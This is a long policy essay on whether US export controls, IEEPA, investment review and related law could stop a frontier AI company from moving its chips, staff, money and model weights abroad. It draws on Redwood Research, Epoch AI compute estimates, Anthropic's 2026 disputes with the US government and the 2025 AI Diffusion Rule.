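# Can national-security restrictions keep frontier AI companies in one country?

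## What a company would have to move, and what a state can block

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are the most capable available or close to it. Most frontier labs are American and most of the rest are Chinese. Both governments treat what these companies make as a matter of national security, and both use trade and investment law to limit where a lab can put its equipment, whom it can serve and who can buy the lab. Can such rules keep a lab or its know-how inside one country, and what does the country lose by trying?

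The question usually comes up when a legislature proposes strict rules and someone objects that companies will go elsewhere. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then in draft. Within days, the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had retracted the warning and had no plans to leave. In a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. After New York paused the building of large data centres in July 2026, ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, warned against "pushing that investment overseas" in *New York’s Data Center Moratorium Risks Slowing America’s AI Future* (2026).

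Altman threatened to withdraw a service from a market. The letter was about people leaving, and the think tank was worried about buildings going elsewhere. None of them described a whole company relocating, which would have to be possible for the objection to work against national rules.

American politicians are likely to hear the argument that strict rules will drive AI companies abroad much more often in 2027. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in July, that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a planned bill that would ban "superintelligence" outright. President Trump has responded to such talk by saying that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Democrats take over Congress in January,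 and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they plan tougher rules, while the president regards the industry as critical for global competition. If labs cannot leave, the argument that they will do so fails. Strict rules could still slow labs at home while foreign rivals carry on, but that is a weaker concern and needs its own evidence.

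### Where the labs and their chips are now

The research group Epoch AI estimates who uses the world's compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab just under a million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 615,000. These estimates have wide ranges (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. All five labs belong to American companies, but Google DeepMind has its head office in London, so a lab's nationality can depend more on who owns it than on where it is based.

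Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI knows of are all American. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about 18 times the roughly 81,000 that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's list of sites covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. The 72% figure doesn't depend on that list being complete, because it comes from customs and production records.

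Who owns the chips matters too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use from cloud companies.

### The six parts of a lab

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a lab would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it to escape US control. A lab also has a legal domicile and customers, and some of these six parts are much easier to move than others.

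Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest thing for a company to move. Anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model. Even a very large model fits on a few drives and can be sent abroad in hours over a fast connection. A company can move training code and data the same way. The rest of a lab's know-how is harder to move, because much of it is its staff's judgement about what to try next.

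Redwood Research concedes that the government's existing powers probably would not stop individuals from leaving the country with their own savings, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with the labs that stayed. This may underestimate them, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which became a frontier lab within a few years. But they did so in the same city, with American investors and American chips, so the example mostly shows how much expertise can achieve when everything else is already available.

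Changing a legal domicile is largely a matter of paperwork, such as setting up a new parent company, holding a shareholder vote and making some filings. It does little to free a lab from a regulator that can still reach its customers, chips or bank. When OpenAI complained that SB 1047 would push people out of California, the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, pointed out that it applied to any company operating in the state, wherever its headquarters.

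A company can relocate without moving its customers. OpenAI serves around a billion users over the internet and could in principle serve them from anywhere, as long as their governments and its own allowed it. Money can be transferred in seconds, but only through banks, which obey sanctions. Raising money abroad is easier than moving money already held at home. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, British officials worked on proposals for a bigger London office and a second stock listing there, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. The company had about 200 employees in Britain at the time, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. An offer like that would move some staff and shares but leave the rest of the lab where it was.

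Compute is also hard to move. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers got 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is a little over half of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of that year. A lab couldn't easily leave its chips behind and buy new ones either. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the whole build-out. But a lab can use chips in another country without moving them, through remote access, which means renting machines there and working on them over the internet.

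### Four things a state may try to hold

Politicians who talk about "keeping AI in the country" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from not distinguishing between them.

One is the company's legal home, which determines where it is incorporated, whose courts it answers to and where it pays tax. Another is the place of training, meaning the country where the chips are. A state may care about this even when the company is its own. Shortly before Trump's second term, the Carnegie Endowment set out the case for keeping big data centres at home or with close allies: a host government with physical access could more easily steal the weights, and might seize the building in a crisis. A state may also want to control service, meaning who gets to use the models and on what terms. The last is capability, the power to build or run models of a given strength,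 which a state may want to keep for itself or at least keep from a rival.

A state can keep an AI company in the country and still lose the use of its models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no way to give access only to US citizens, so it switched the models off for everyone (Mondaq, 2026). It could start restoring general access only after the department lifted the controls on June 30. During that time, most Americans could not use the models, even though the company, its staff, its chips and its weights all stayed in the United States.

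A state can also keep a company and its training without controlling the service or the model's capability. If a lab stays in its home city and trains every model there but publishes the weights, anyone can download them and, with enough chips, run a copy.

Capability is the hardest of the four to keep in one country, since a foreign rival can build its own without taking anything. Controls may even encourage this. Supporters of wide exports interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment argue that a country shut out of American technology will pay for an alternative. The analysis mentions that Saudi Arabia put $400 million into the Chinese AI company Zhipu after facing limits on buying advanced US chips. One investment doesn't prove the point, and Saudi Arabia might have made it anyway. Still, a rule that keeps chips at home can fail to stop capability from developing abroad.

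### The legal tools

American export control rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date and gives the president broad authority over items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some goods made abroad. A covered item needs a licence only if a further rule requires one for that item, destination, user or use, and BIS can write new rules of this kind without a new law. One large exception is published information and software, so a lab that posts its weights online has probably removed them from these controls permanently.

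A company can export an item without transferring ownership. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", so a lab that shipped its own chips to its own building in Canada would be exporting them.

The same definition covers the "deemed export", which happens without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021) explains that letting the person look at the plans or talking them through the technology counts as a release. Releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, doesn't count. This power is intrusive for labs that hire internationally, because the government could require a licence before a foreign engineer in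 San Francisco reads the training code.

BIS can tell a single company in an "is informed" letter that a certain activity now needs a licence, and the public may never see the text. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces this power to a part of ECRA concerned with weapons of mass destruction, and notes that the Commerce Department has used it fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The June order to Anthropic was most likely issued under the same power, on an unprecedented scale.

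The foreign direct product rule extends US law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In June 2026, BIS imposed a $36 million penalty on the German company Bosch over shipments to Huawei, which it valued at about $72 million over four years. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the shipments needed US licences because two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made the sensors and car software in plants that relied on equipment derived from US technology. The rule matters to AI labs because it gives the US government a say in who gets new chips almost anywhere. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and chipmakers depend on American equipment and software.

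Unlike export controls, which cover items, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers transactions. Once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act allows the government to freeze assets and block any deal in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It could apply to a lab that left all its chips behind and moved only its money and its weights. It is debatable whether a domestic company's departure is a threat "from abroad", though Redwood Research expects that a president could make the wording fit. Neither invoking IEEPA nor changing the export rules requires a vote in Congress.

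Foreign-investment review lets a government examine a foreign buyer's purchase of a domestic company, or of a stake in one, and forbid it on security grounds. In the United States, an interagency committee known as CFIUS reviews the purchase, and the president can block it. In China, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, plays a central role. It ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

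China has counterparts to several of the American tools. It licenses exports of listed technologies as well as goods, and its currency controls serve some of the same purposes as IEEPA. But it has far less control than the United States over chip production in other countries. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and few foreign labs would be much affected if China cut off their access to its chips.

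China can impose exit bans, which stop a named person from leaving the country. The authorities can do this on national-security grounds without charging the person with a crime. The United States mostly lacks this power. American courts can take the passport of a defendant awaiting trial, but the government has no general power to stop engineers from leaving because of what they know. Export law would prohibit an engineer from taking controlled files abroad but not from leaving without them, although explaining controlled technology to a new employer on arrival might well be an offence.

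## Could a US frontier lab move abroad?

No American frontier lab has tried to leave the country, so the US government's ability to stop one is untested. The 2026 essay from Redwood Research gives the fullest argument that it could. According to the essay, a lab would fall behind unless it took things that the president can already block, it could not take them secretly, and the government would badly want to keep the lab. The argument is convincing about chips and money but weaker about headquarters, staff and model weights.

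### Why a lab might want to go

Redwood Research suggests a lab might want to leave if American democracy were breaking down, the government were using its powers to punish companies, or federal rules had become too strict. Its example of punishment is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which has since led to two conflicting court rulings.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on February 27 that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a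 "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. On August 27 a federal judge in California threw out the designation under the narrower law, which requires an "adversary" engaged in sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 purchasing law called FASCSA. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse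 certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

So one designation is still in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by early December. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

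The designation costs Anthropic defence business, which gives a lab a reason to leave, but it doesn't limit where the company may operate or whom else it may serve. The government can use export controls, by contrast, both to punish a lab at home and to stop it from moving abroad. In October a senior official said openly that export controls were a suitable way to discipline labs.

That official was Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. Trump announced the force on October 4, after the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards that he called "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI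 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Michael is building the system through which labs will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards). The force's leaders have warned labs not to report these late, but its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

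Because the accord is voluntary and there is no new law, enforcement has to rely on powers the government already has. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep labs in line, he said they were. By his account, Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours, a reference to the June order on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Michael was talking about how labs behave, not where they are based, but a lab that wanted to leave the country to escape such treatment would face the same export regulations.

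### What the president could block

Redwood Research considers a move meant to put a lab beyond the US government's power. Moving to Toronto while still renting machines from Amazon or Microsoft would not achieve this, because the government could give orders to those companies.

AI chips already fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the president can tighten without Congress. The government has used these rules to cut off a single company, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, but that case concerned sales to a foreign firm, not an American firm moving its own equipment abroad.

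IEEPA covers most of the rest. Besides blocking deals in which a foreigner has an interest, the president can use it to prohibit "any transactions in foreign exchange" and the export of currency or securities, according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Presidential authorities*. A departing lab would have to rent a building, open bank accounts, pay foreign staff and probably transfer its shares to a new parent company, and the president could block each of these. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison. Congress can end an emergency declared under IEEPA only by passing a resolution that the president signs, or by overriding a veto.

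Changing a lab's legal home is the easiest part of a move, but doing it first would give the US government more power over everything the lab still had to move. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules count companies not incorporated in the United States as foreign persons. If Anthropic reincorporated in Canada, it would become a foreign person, and its engineers in San Francisco could need a licence to share controlled technology with their own employer. A Canadian parent would also have an interest in everything the lab owned in the United States, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest of this kind before the president can block property.

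### Where IEEPA stops

IEEPA has limits that a lab could test in court. One is that the threat must come from abroad, though this has not constrained presidents much so far. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, the oldest declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

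The Berman Amendment is a more serious problem for the government, because it stops the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials". The 1988 version listed publications, films, posters, photographs and tapes but not model weights, and no court has settled whether the amendment protects them. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its outputs arguably qualify, and the company Legion Legaltech made that argument in a lawsuit against the June order. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA.

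The exemption doesn't cover items already under certain export controls, which PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1702* describes as supporting nonproliferation or antiterrorism. Congress repealed the sections that define those controls in 2018, so the government and a lab could argue about whether today's export rules count in their place. Even if the lab won that argument, the Commerce Department could still try to control the weights under the EAR, which contains no Berman Amendment. The exemption also wouldn't protect the lab's chips or payroll accounts, because they aren't informational material.

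On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs, even though the statute lets him "regulate" imports. Redwood Research argues that stopping a company from leaving is different, because it is a plain prohibition, while tariffs are taxes. The opinion supports this distinction, because the Court wrote that the powers listed in the statute cover "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce" and gave prohibiting transactions as one example.

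A lab's lawyers would do better with a part of the opinion that only three justices supported. Roberts wrote there that the president needs clear permission from Congress before claiming a power of enormous economic and political significance, and that the tariffs were more doubtful because no president had used IEEPA to impose them before. Using IEEPA to keep an American company in the country would also be new. But the statute explicitly lists blocking and prohibiting, and it doesn't mention tariffs, so the argument would be harder to win here than it was against the tariffs. A lab would probably lose a challenge to restrictions on moving its money abroad, but it might win one over its model weights.

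The lab would also have to stay in business until it won in court. Anthropic's challenges to its designation took nearly six months to reach a final ruling in California and longer in Washington. A judge can suspend an order sooner, but a fairly short delay could ruin a lab that can't pay its staff or cloud bills.

### A million chips, a few thousand at a time

Suppose a lab ignored the law and tried to smuggle its hardware abroad. A million H100 chips would give it somewhat less compute than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, according to Redwood Research, so moving a million would take 200 shipments of 5,000 chips or 500 shipments of 2,000.

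Unlike an ordinary smuggler, a famous lab couldn't lose a shipment and carry on, because the government would learn from one discovery what was happening and where to find the remaining chips. If inspectors stopped just 1% of shipments at random, a lab sending 200 shipments would get them all through about 13% of the time, and a lab sending 500 would do so less than 1% of the time. If they stopped 5%, the chance for 200 shipments would be about 1 in 28,500. A lab could send fewer shipments by taking newer chips, some of which do the work of two or more H100s. But even with 100 shipments and a 1% inspection rate, its chance of getting them all through would be only about 37%.

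Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so illegal trade on this scale is possible. But they did it over several years, through many buyers and sellers who could each fail without bringing down the others. They also mostly needed chips that weren't in use yet, whereas a lab would have to remove machines from working data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the machines they use, so Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have to help and would be breaking the law too. Redwood Research adds that hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate the move without the press finding out. Nvidia has also built technology for checking where a chip is, which the government plans to use.

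### Starting again with new chips

The lab could instead leave its chips behind. Even if it got a copy of its weights out, 300 of its best people followed, and it set up in a friendly country with plenty of electricity, it would still need a million new chips.

A lab that moved abroad would probably try to buy chips from Nvidia first. Nvidia is American and would need a licence to sell to it. AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they are American too. The lab could design its own chip and ask TSMC in Taiwan to make it, but the foreign direct product rule lets the US government forbid such an order. The government used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

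Renting would not get the lab much further. If an American cloud company owns a data centre in Norway or Malaysia, Washington can still restrict who rents it. A foreign-owned cloud company could agree to host the lab, but it almost certainly runs on American-designed chips and will want more of them next year, so Washington can threaten its supply. Roughly 18% of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China, and it is already in use. China makes its own chips, but too few even for Chinese labs.

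The lab would also need a bank. Under IEEPA, the US government could cut it off from American banks and investors. Redwood Research points out that essentially every major international bank would also stay away, because they all want to do business in the United States. Without a bank, the lab would find it difficult even to pay salaries. If the president banned dealings with the company, it could also lose its American customers the same day.

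The lab would still have its model, but its rivals in the US would keep training new ones, and without much compute the lab would struggle to keep up. Redwood Research makes an exception for a company already extremely far ahead of all the others. This exception is of limited help because the government would watch such a company most closely.

### Would a president want to?

These powers matter only if a president would use them. Redwood Research compares a lab's departure to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects that the press and Congress would be alarmed, that people would fear other companies following, and that the president would be under pressure to act at once. It also cites the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and a Biden administration document that said chipmaking must not move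 offshore.

Moving to an allied country might not help a lab escape US restrictions. The United States has threatened allies to make them enforce its chip restrictions against China, and it used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. To limit the diplomatic damage, it could target the lab rather than the host country by prosecuting the lab's leaders and cutting off its American cloud services.

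Several readers of the essay were less sure. One pointed out that Trump has gone out of his way to let Nvidia sell chips to China, and questioned why Washington would go to such lengths over a company moving to Canada when it lets its main rival buy American chips. The author called this fair evidence, but only a weak reason to expect a more permissive government. Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States when it sells abroad, and officials can argue that such sales make other countries dependent on American technology. Officials could claim neither benefit for a lab that had left. The government can also block chip sales next year if it changes its mind, but it would struggle to make a company come back. This last reply is the most persuasive, since it would apply even to a president who cared little about AI.

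The events of 2026 are better evidence than any of these analogies. The Trump administration has shown that it will use export law against an American lab very quickly, and Michael has said that it could do so again. His remarks also suggest that the administration would not want Anthropic to leave, even though it treats the company as a security risk. It objects to a lab deciding how the military may use a model, and it is unlikely to be happier if the model is under a foreign government's control.

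### What could leave anyway

A company could leave the United States more easily than the essay's title suggests. One reader noted that a frontier lab doesn't have to run its own data centres, so it could move to Europe and rent computers in the United States. The lab would then have a European head office, European courts for its corporate disputes and perhaps a different tax bill. But the essay's argument still holds, because the lab's training would take place under American law and the move wouldn't free it from a federal limit on training.

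The objection still holds for staff, who can also leave. Mistral, a French AI company, was founded by people from Meta and Google DeepMind. It recruits from American labs and buys American chips, and the US government either supports this or does not object. The author doubted that departing staff could bring enough with them to matter, and expected the government to react more strongly to a mass departure than to a gradual one. Mistral's record is consistent with that doubt, since its models have remained behind the best American ones. It also shows how weak the law is against gradual losses. No single resignation would justify an emergency, but after enough of them a foreign company could have most of the people who once made a lab successful.

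Redwood Research's essay is weakest on model weights. It says that moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal, but a reader replied that weights don't currently seem to be under export restrictions. The reader has a point. The Biden administration created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that contained it in May 2025. According to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights themselves probably does count as releasing technology, but it is now unclear whether any rule requires a licence for it.

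The Commerce Department could close this gap with a letter to the lab, much as it did in June. But a letter applies only from the day it arrives, and a lab can copy its weights abroad in hours. A lab that did this before the government suspected anything might not break any export rule. Its intellectual property would be out of the country, but the lab would still need chips and money to do much with it.

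A lab could also move gradually by building each new data centre abroad. Today's chips will be out of date in a few years, so the lab could eventually have most of its compute outside the United States without moving any used chips. Redwood Research expects a strong government reaction even to this approach, and every new chip would still depend on a supply chain that the US government can interrupt. The lab would have to spend billions of dollars before learning whether the government would tolerate the move.

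### Where would it go?

In June, after the order against Anthropic's models, a columnist in CounterPunch urged Anthropic and other AI companies to move their legal homes and operations out of the United States. The columnist suggested they look for a government that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and reasonable taxes, and was confident that one existed but did not name one.

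To move abroad, a US frontier lab would need a country rich enough to support it and independent enough to defy the US government. One reader of the essay could think of only three powers that qualify: the United States itself, China and the European Union. China is independent enough, but it is short of chips, and its government would be at least as controlling as the American one. Few of the lab's American staff would probably follow it there.

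The EU has a large market and more reason than before to want its own AI industry, but it relies heavily on American cloud companies and has much less venture capital. Another reader, citing Crunchbase, put 2025 venture investment at $340 billion in the United States, about 60% of the world total, and $58 billion in Europe. The same reader thought this gap was enough to keep a lab in the United States, even without export law. That may overstate the gap's effect, because investors can send money across borders and frontier labs also raise money from large technology companies and governments. But if the US president had forbidden Americans to invest, a lab in Europe would depend much more on European money.

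Britain and Canada would be more comfortable for the staff, but both depend on the United States for trade and defence. The essay's author suggested Saudi Arabia as a possible host if it could supply the financing. Saudi Arabia has the money and the energy, but still needs American permission to buy the best chips.

The author also replied that a country hosting a lab with near-human AI might become powerful enough to stand up to Washington. A reader objected that the timing doesn't work. If the lab already has such a system, so does the country it is trying to leave, which can send soldiers to seize the servers. If the lab doesn't have one yet, it can't yet give its new host that power. The objection seems right for a sudden move. It is less clearly right for a lab that left early and became strong abroad, but that lab would have needed years of American chips.

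### Keeping a lab in and taking it over

Stopping a lab from leaving is much easier, legally, than nationalising it. Redwood Research notes that the president can't seize private property without authorisation from Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that once allowed such seizures have expired. In the best-known precedent, President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back.

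IEEPA makes a similar distinction between freezing property and taking it. When the president freezes an account, the owner still owns the money but can't use it. Congress added a power of confiscation in 2001, and President Bush used it in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in the United States. He first determined that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities, according to the order reproduced by Counsel Stack. That power is meant for foreign enemies and would be no use against an American lab in peacetime.

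Nationalising a lab would also be more expensive than stopping it from moving abroad, because the government normally has to pay for property it takes but not for refusing an export licence. It would then have to run the lab, and the researchers could resign immediately. Redwood Research therefore expects the government to be able to keep labs in the country some time before it could nationalise one, if it ever does either. In between, it could require labs to accept government oversight, which is easier to impose when they can't move abroad.

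### Threatening to leave

If all this is right, labs can't credibly threaten Washington with relocation. They aimed their earlier threats and warnings at other governments, with mixed results. Altman warned in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU, but dropped the warning within days. The EU passed its AI Act the following year, and OpenAI still operates there. After OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive people out of California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were.

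In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, where officials were examining the company's plan to restructure its for-profit business. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave. The following month the state's attorney general allowed the restructuring and listed a promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. So the possibility of leaving may have given OpenAI some bargaining power, even though it never officially threatened to go.

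California has much less power than Washington to keep a lab from leaving. A company can move from San Francisco to Austin without an export licence, and no governor can freeze its bank account to stop it. Federal politicians should worry less about a lab leaving the country and more about where it grows, since it can credibly threaten to build its next data centre or hire its next 500 engineers abroad. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration has rescinded it.

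## Limits on computing abroad under the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to keep half of their compute in the United States. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the main limits never took effect. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, describes the rule as possibly the most ambitious use of technology policy as statecraft in modern history. It also gives a baseline for judging the Trump administration's later deals with the Gulf states.

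### Three groups of countries

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer was and where its parent company was headquartered.

Eighteen allies got almost the same treatment as the United States: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven other European countries. Companies from these countries could receive chips there in any quantity without a licence. BIS would normally refuse any application to send chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in a middle group, so India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland had the same status as Yemen. CSIS suspects that Washington required both loyalty to the United States and export enforcement as strict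 as its own for the top group.

From 2025 to the end of 2027, a country in the middle group could import chips with a combined "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the allowance if the country's government gave security assurances, but would refuse applications beyond the limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the overwhelming majority of chip orders in this category.

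A company from a middle-group country could also apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. To qualify, the company had to meet strict security standards and stop depending on Chinese AI chips and network equipment.

Fifty thousand H100s is about 4% of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The cap measured processing power, so a country could not have gotten more compute by buying better chips. CSIS calculates that about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would have reached the cap.

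### A company with a million chips

Large American cloud companies could avoid the country caps by applying for "universal" status. A single approval then let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, they had to limit the share of their AI computing power that they placed abroad. For an American company with a million identical chips, the limits would have worked out like this:

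| Location | Share allowed | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| All foreign countries together | at most 50% | at most 500,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

The company could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Norway, but only 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates. It would have needed at least four countries in the middle group to place the full 250,000 chips allowed there. Because the limits were shares of the company's total chips, once it reached 7% in the UAE, it would have needed about 13,300 new chips elsewhere for every 1,000 it added there.

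The industry as a whole was already close to these shares. CSIS cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that over half of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States, and over three quarters was in the United States and the 18 allies combined. Some companies would still have had to change their plans. Oracle intended to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

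The rule would have done little, however, to stop a lab from moving to an allied country. The requirement to keep half of a company's chips at home applied only to American companies with universal status, and a company that built only in the United States and allied countries didn't need that status. As the rule was worded, a lab that owned its chips could have sent all of them to Canada, and moved its head office there too, after filing a certificate with BIS. A lab that rented its chips would have had even more freedom, because the requirement counted only chips that a company and its affiliates owned. The drafters were evidently more worried about China and the United Arab Emirates than about Canada, but the president could have closed this gap quickly if a lab had tried to use it.

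Universal status also came with detailed security conditions. Data centres could not have windows in their main server areas and needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to give BIS a full count of their chips twice a year.

### Limits on training and weights

A company with universal status needed BIS's permission to train the largest closed models outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to rent machines for such training to a company from outside those 19 countries. It could still run finished models in middle-group countries and sell access to them there. The rule was therefore meant to keep training and capability within the 19 countries, while leaving companies mostly free to offer finished models elsewhere.

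The rule also created a new export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the computing for such a model would cost more than $100 million. Sending the weights abroad required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if the recipient came from outside the top group. American and allied companies were exempt if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside the embargoed countries, so this control would not have stopped a lab from taking its model to Canada either.

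The control also applied to the weights of models that foreign companies trained on chips covered by US export rules. An Emirati company that trained a very large model in Abu Dhabi could have needed US permission to send it to Kenya.

The rule exempted published weights, and they also affected the threshold for closed models. It did not control a closed model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model. Each stronger open-weight release could therefore raise the threshold and free some closed models from control. This made some sense, because a licence requirement achieves little if a rival can download an equally good model. But it meant the rule could protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, and anyone, including a Chinese lab, could shrink that lead by publishing a strong enough model.

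### The case for keeping compute at home

The Carnegie Endowment interviewed dozens of people in companies, universities and governments in the months before the rule came out. Those who wanted to keep compute and weights among close allies tended to expect dramatic advances in AI within a few years. They argued that if AI will soon accelerate science and help people design weapons, whoever controls the data centres will have a large military and economic advantage, so a country should not build them where another government could take control of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in a June 2024 memo.

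Supporters of this view could point to precedents. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, and Iran nationalised British oil interests in the same decade. Chinese spies can also work more easily in the Gulf states than in the United States or its closest allies.

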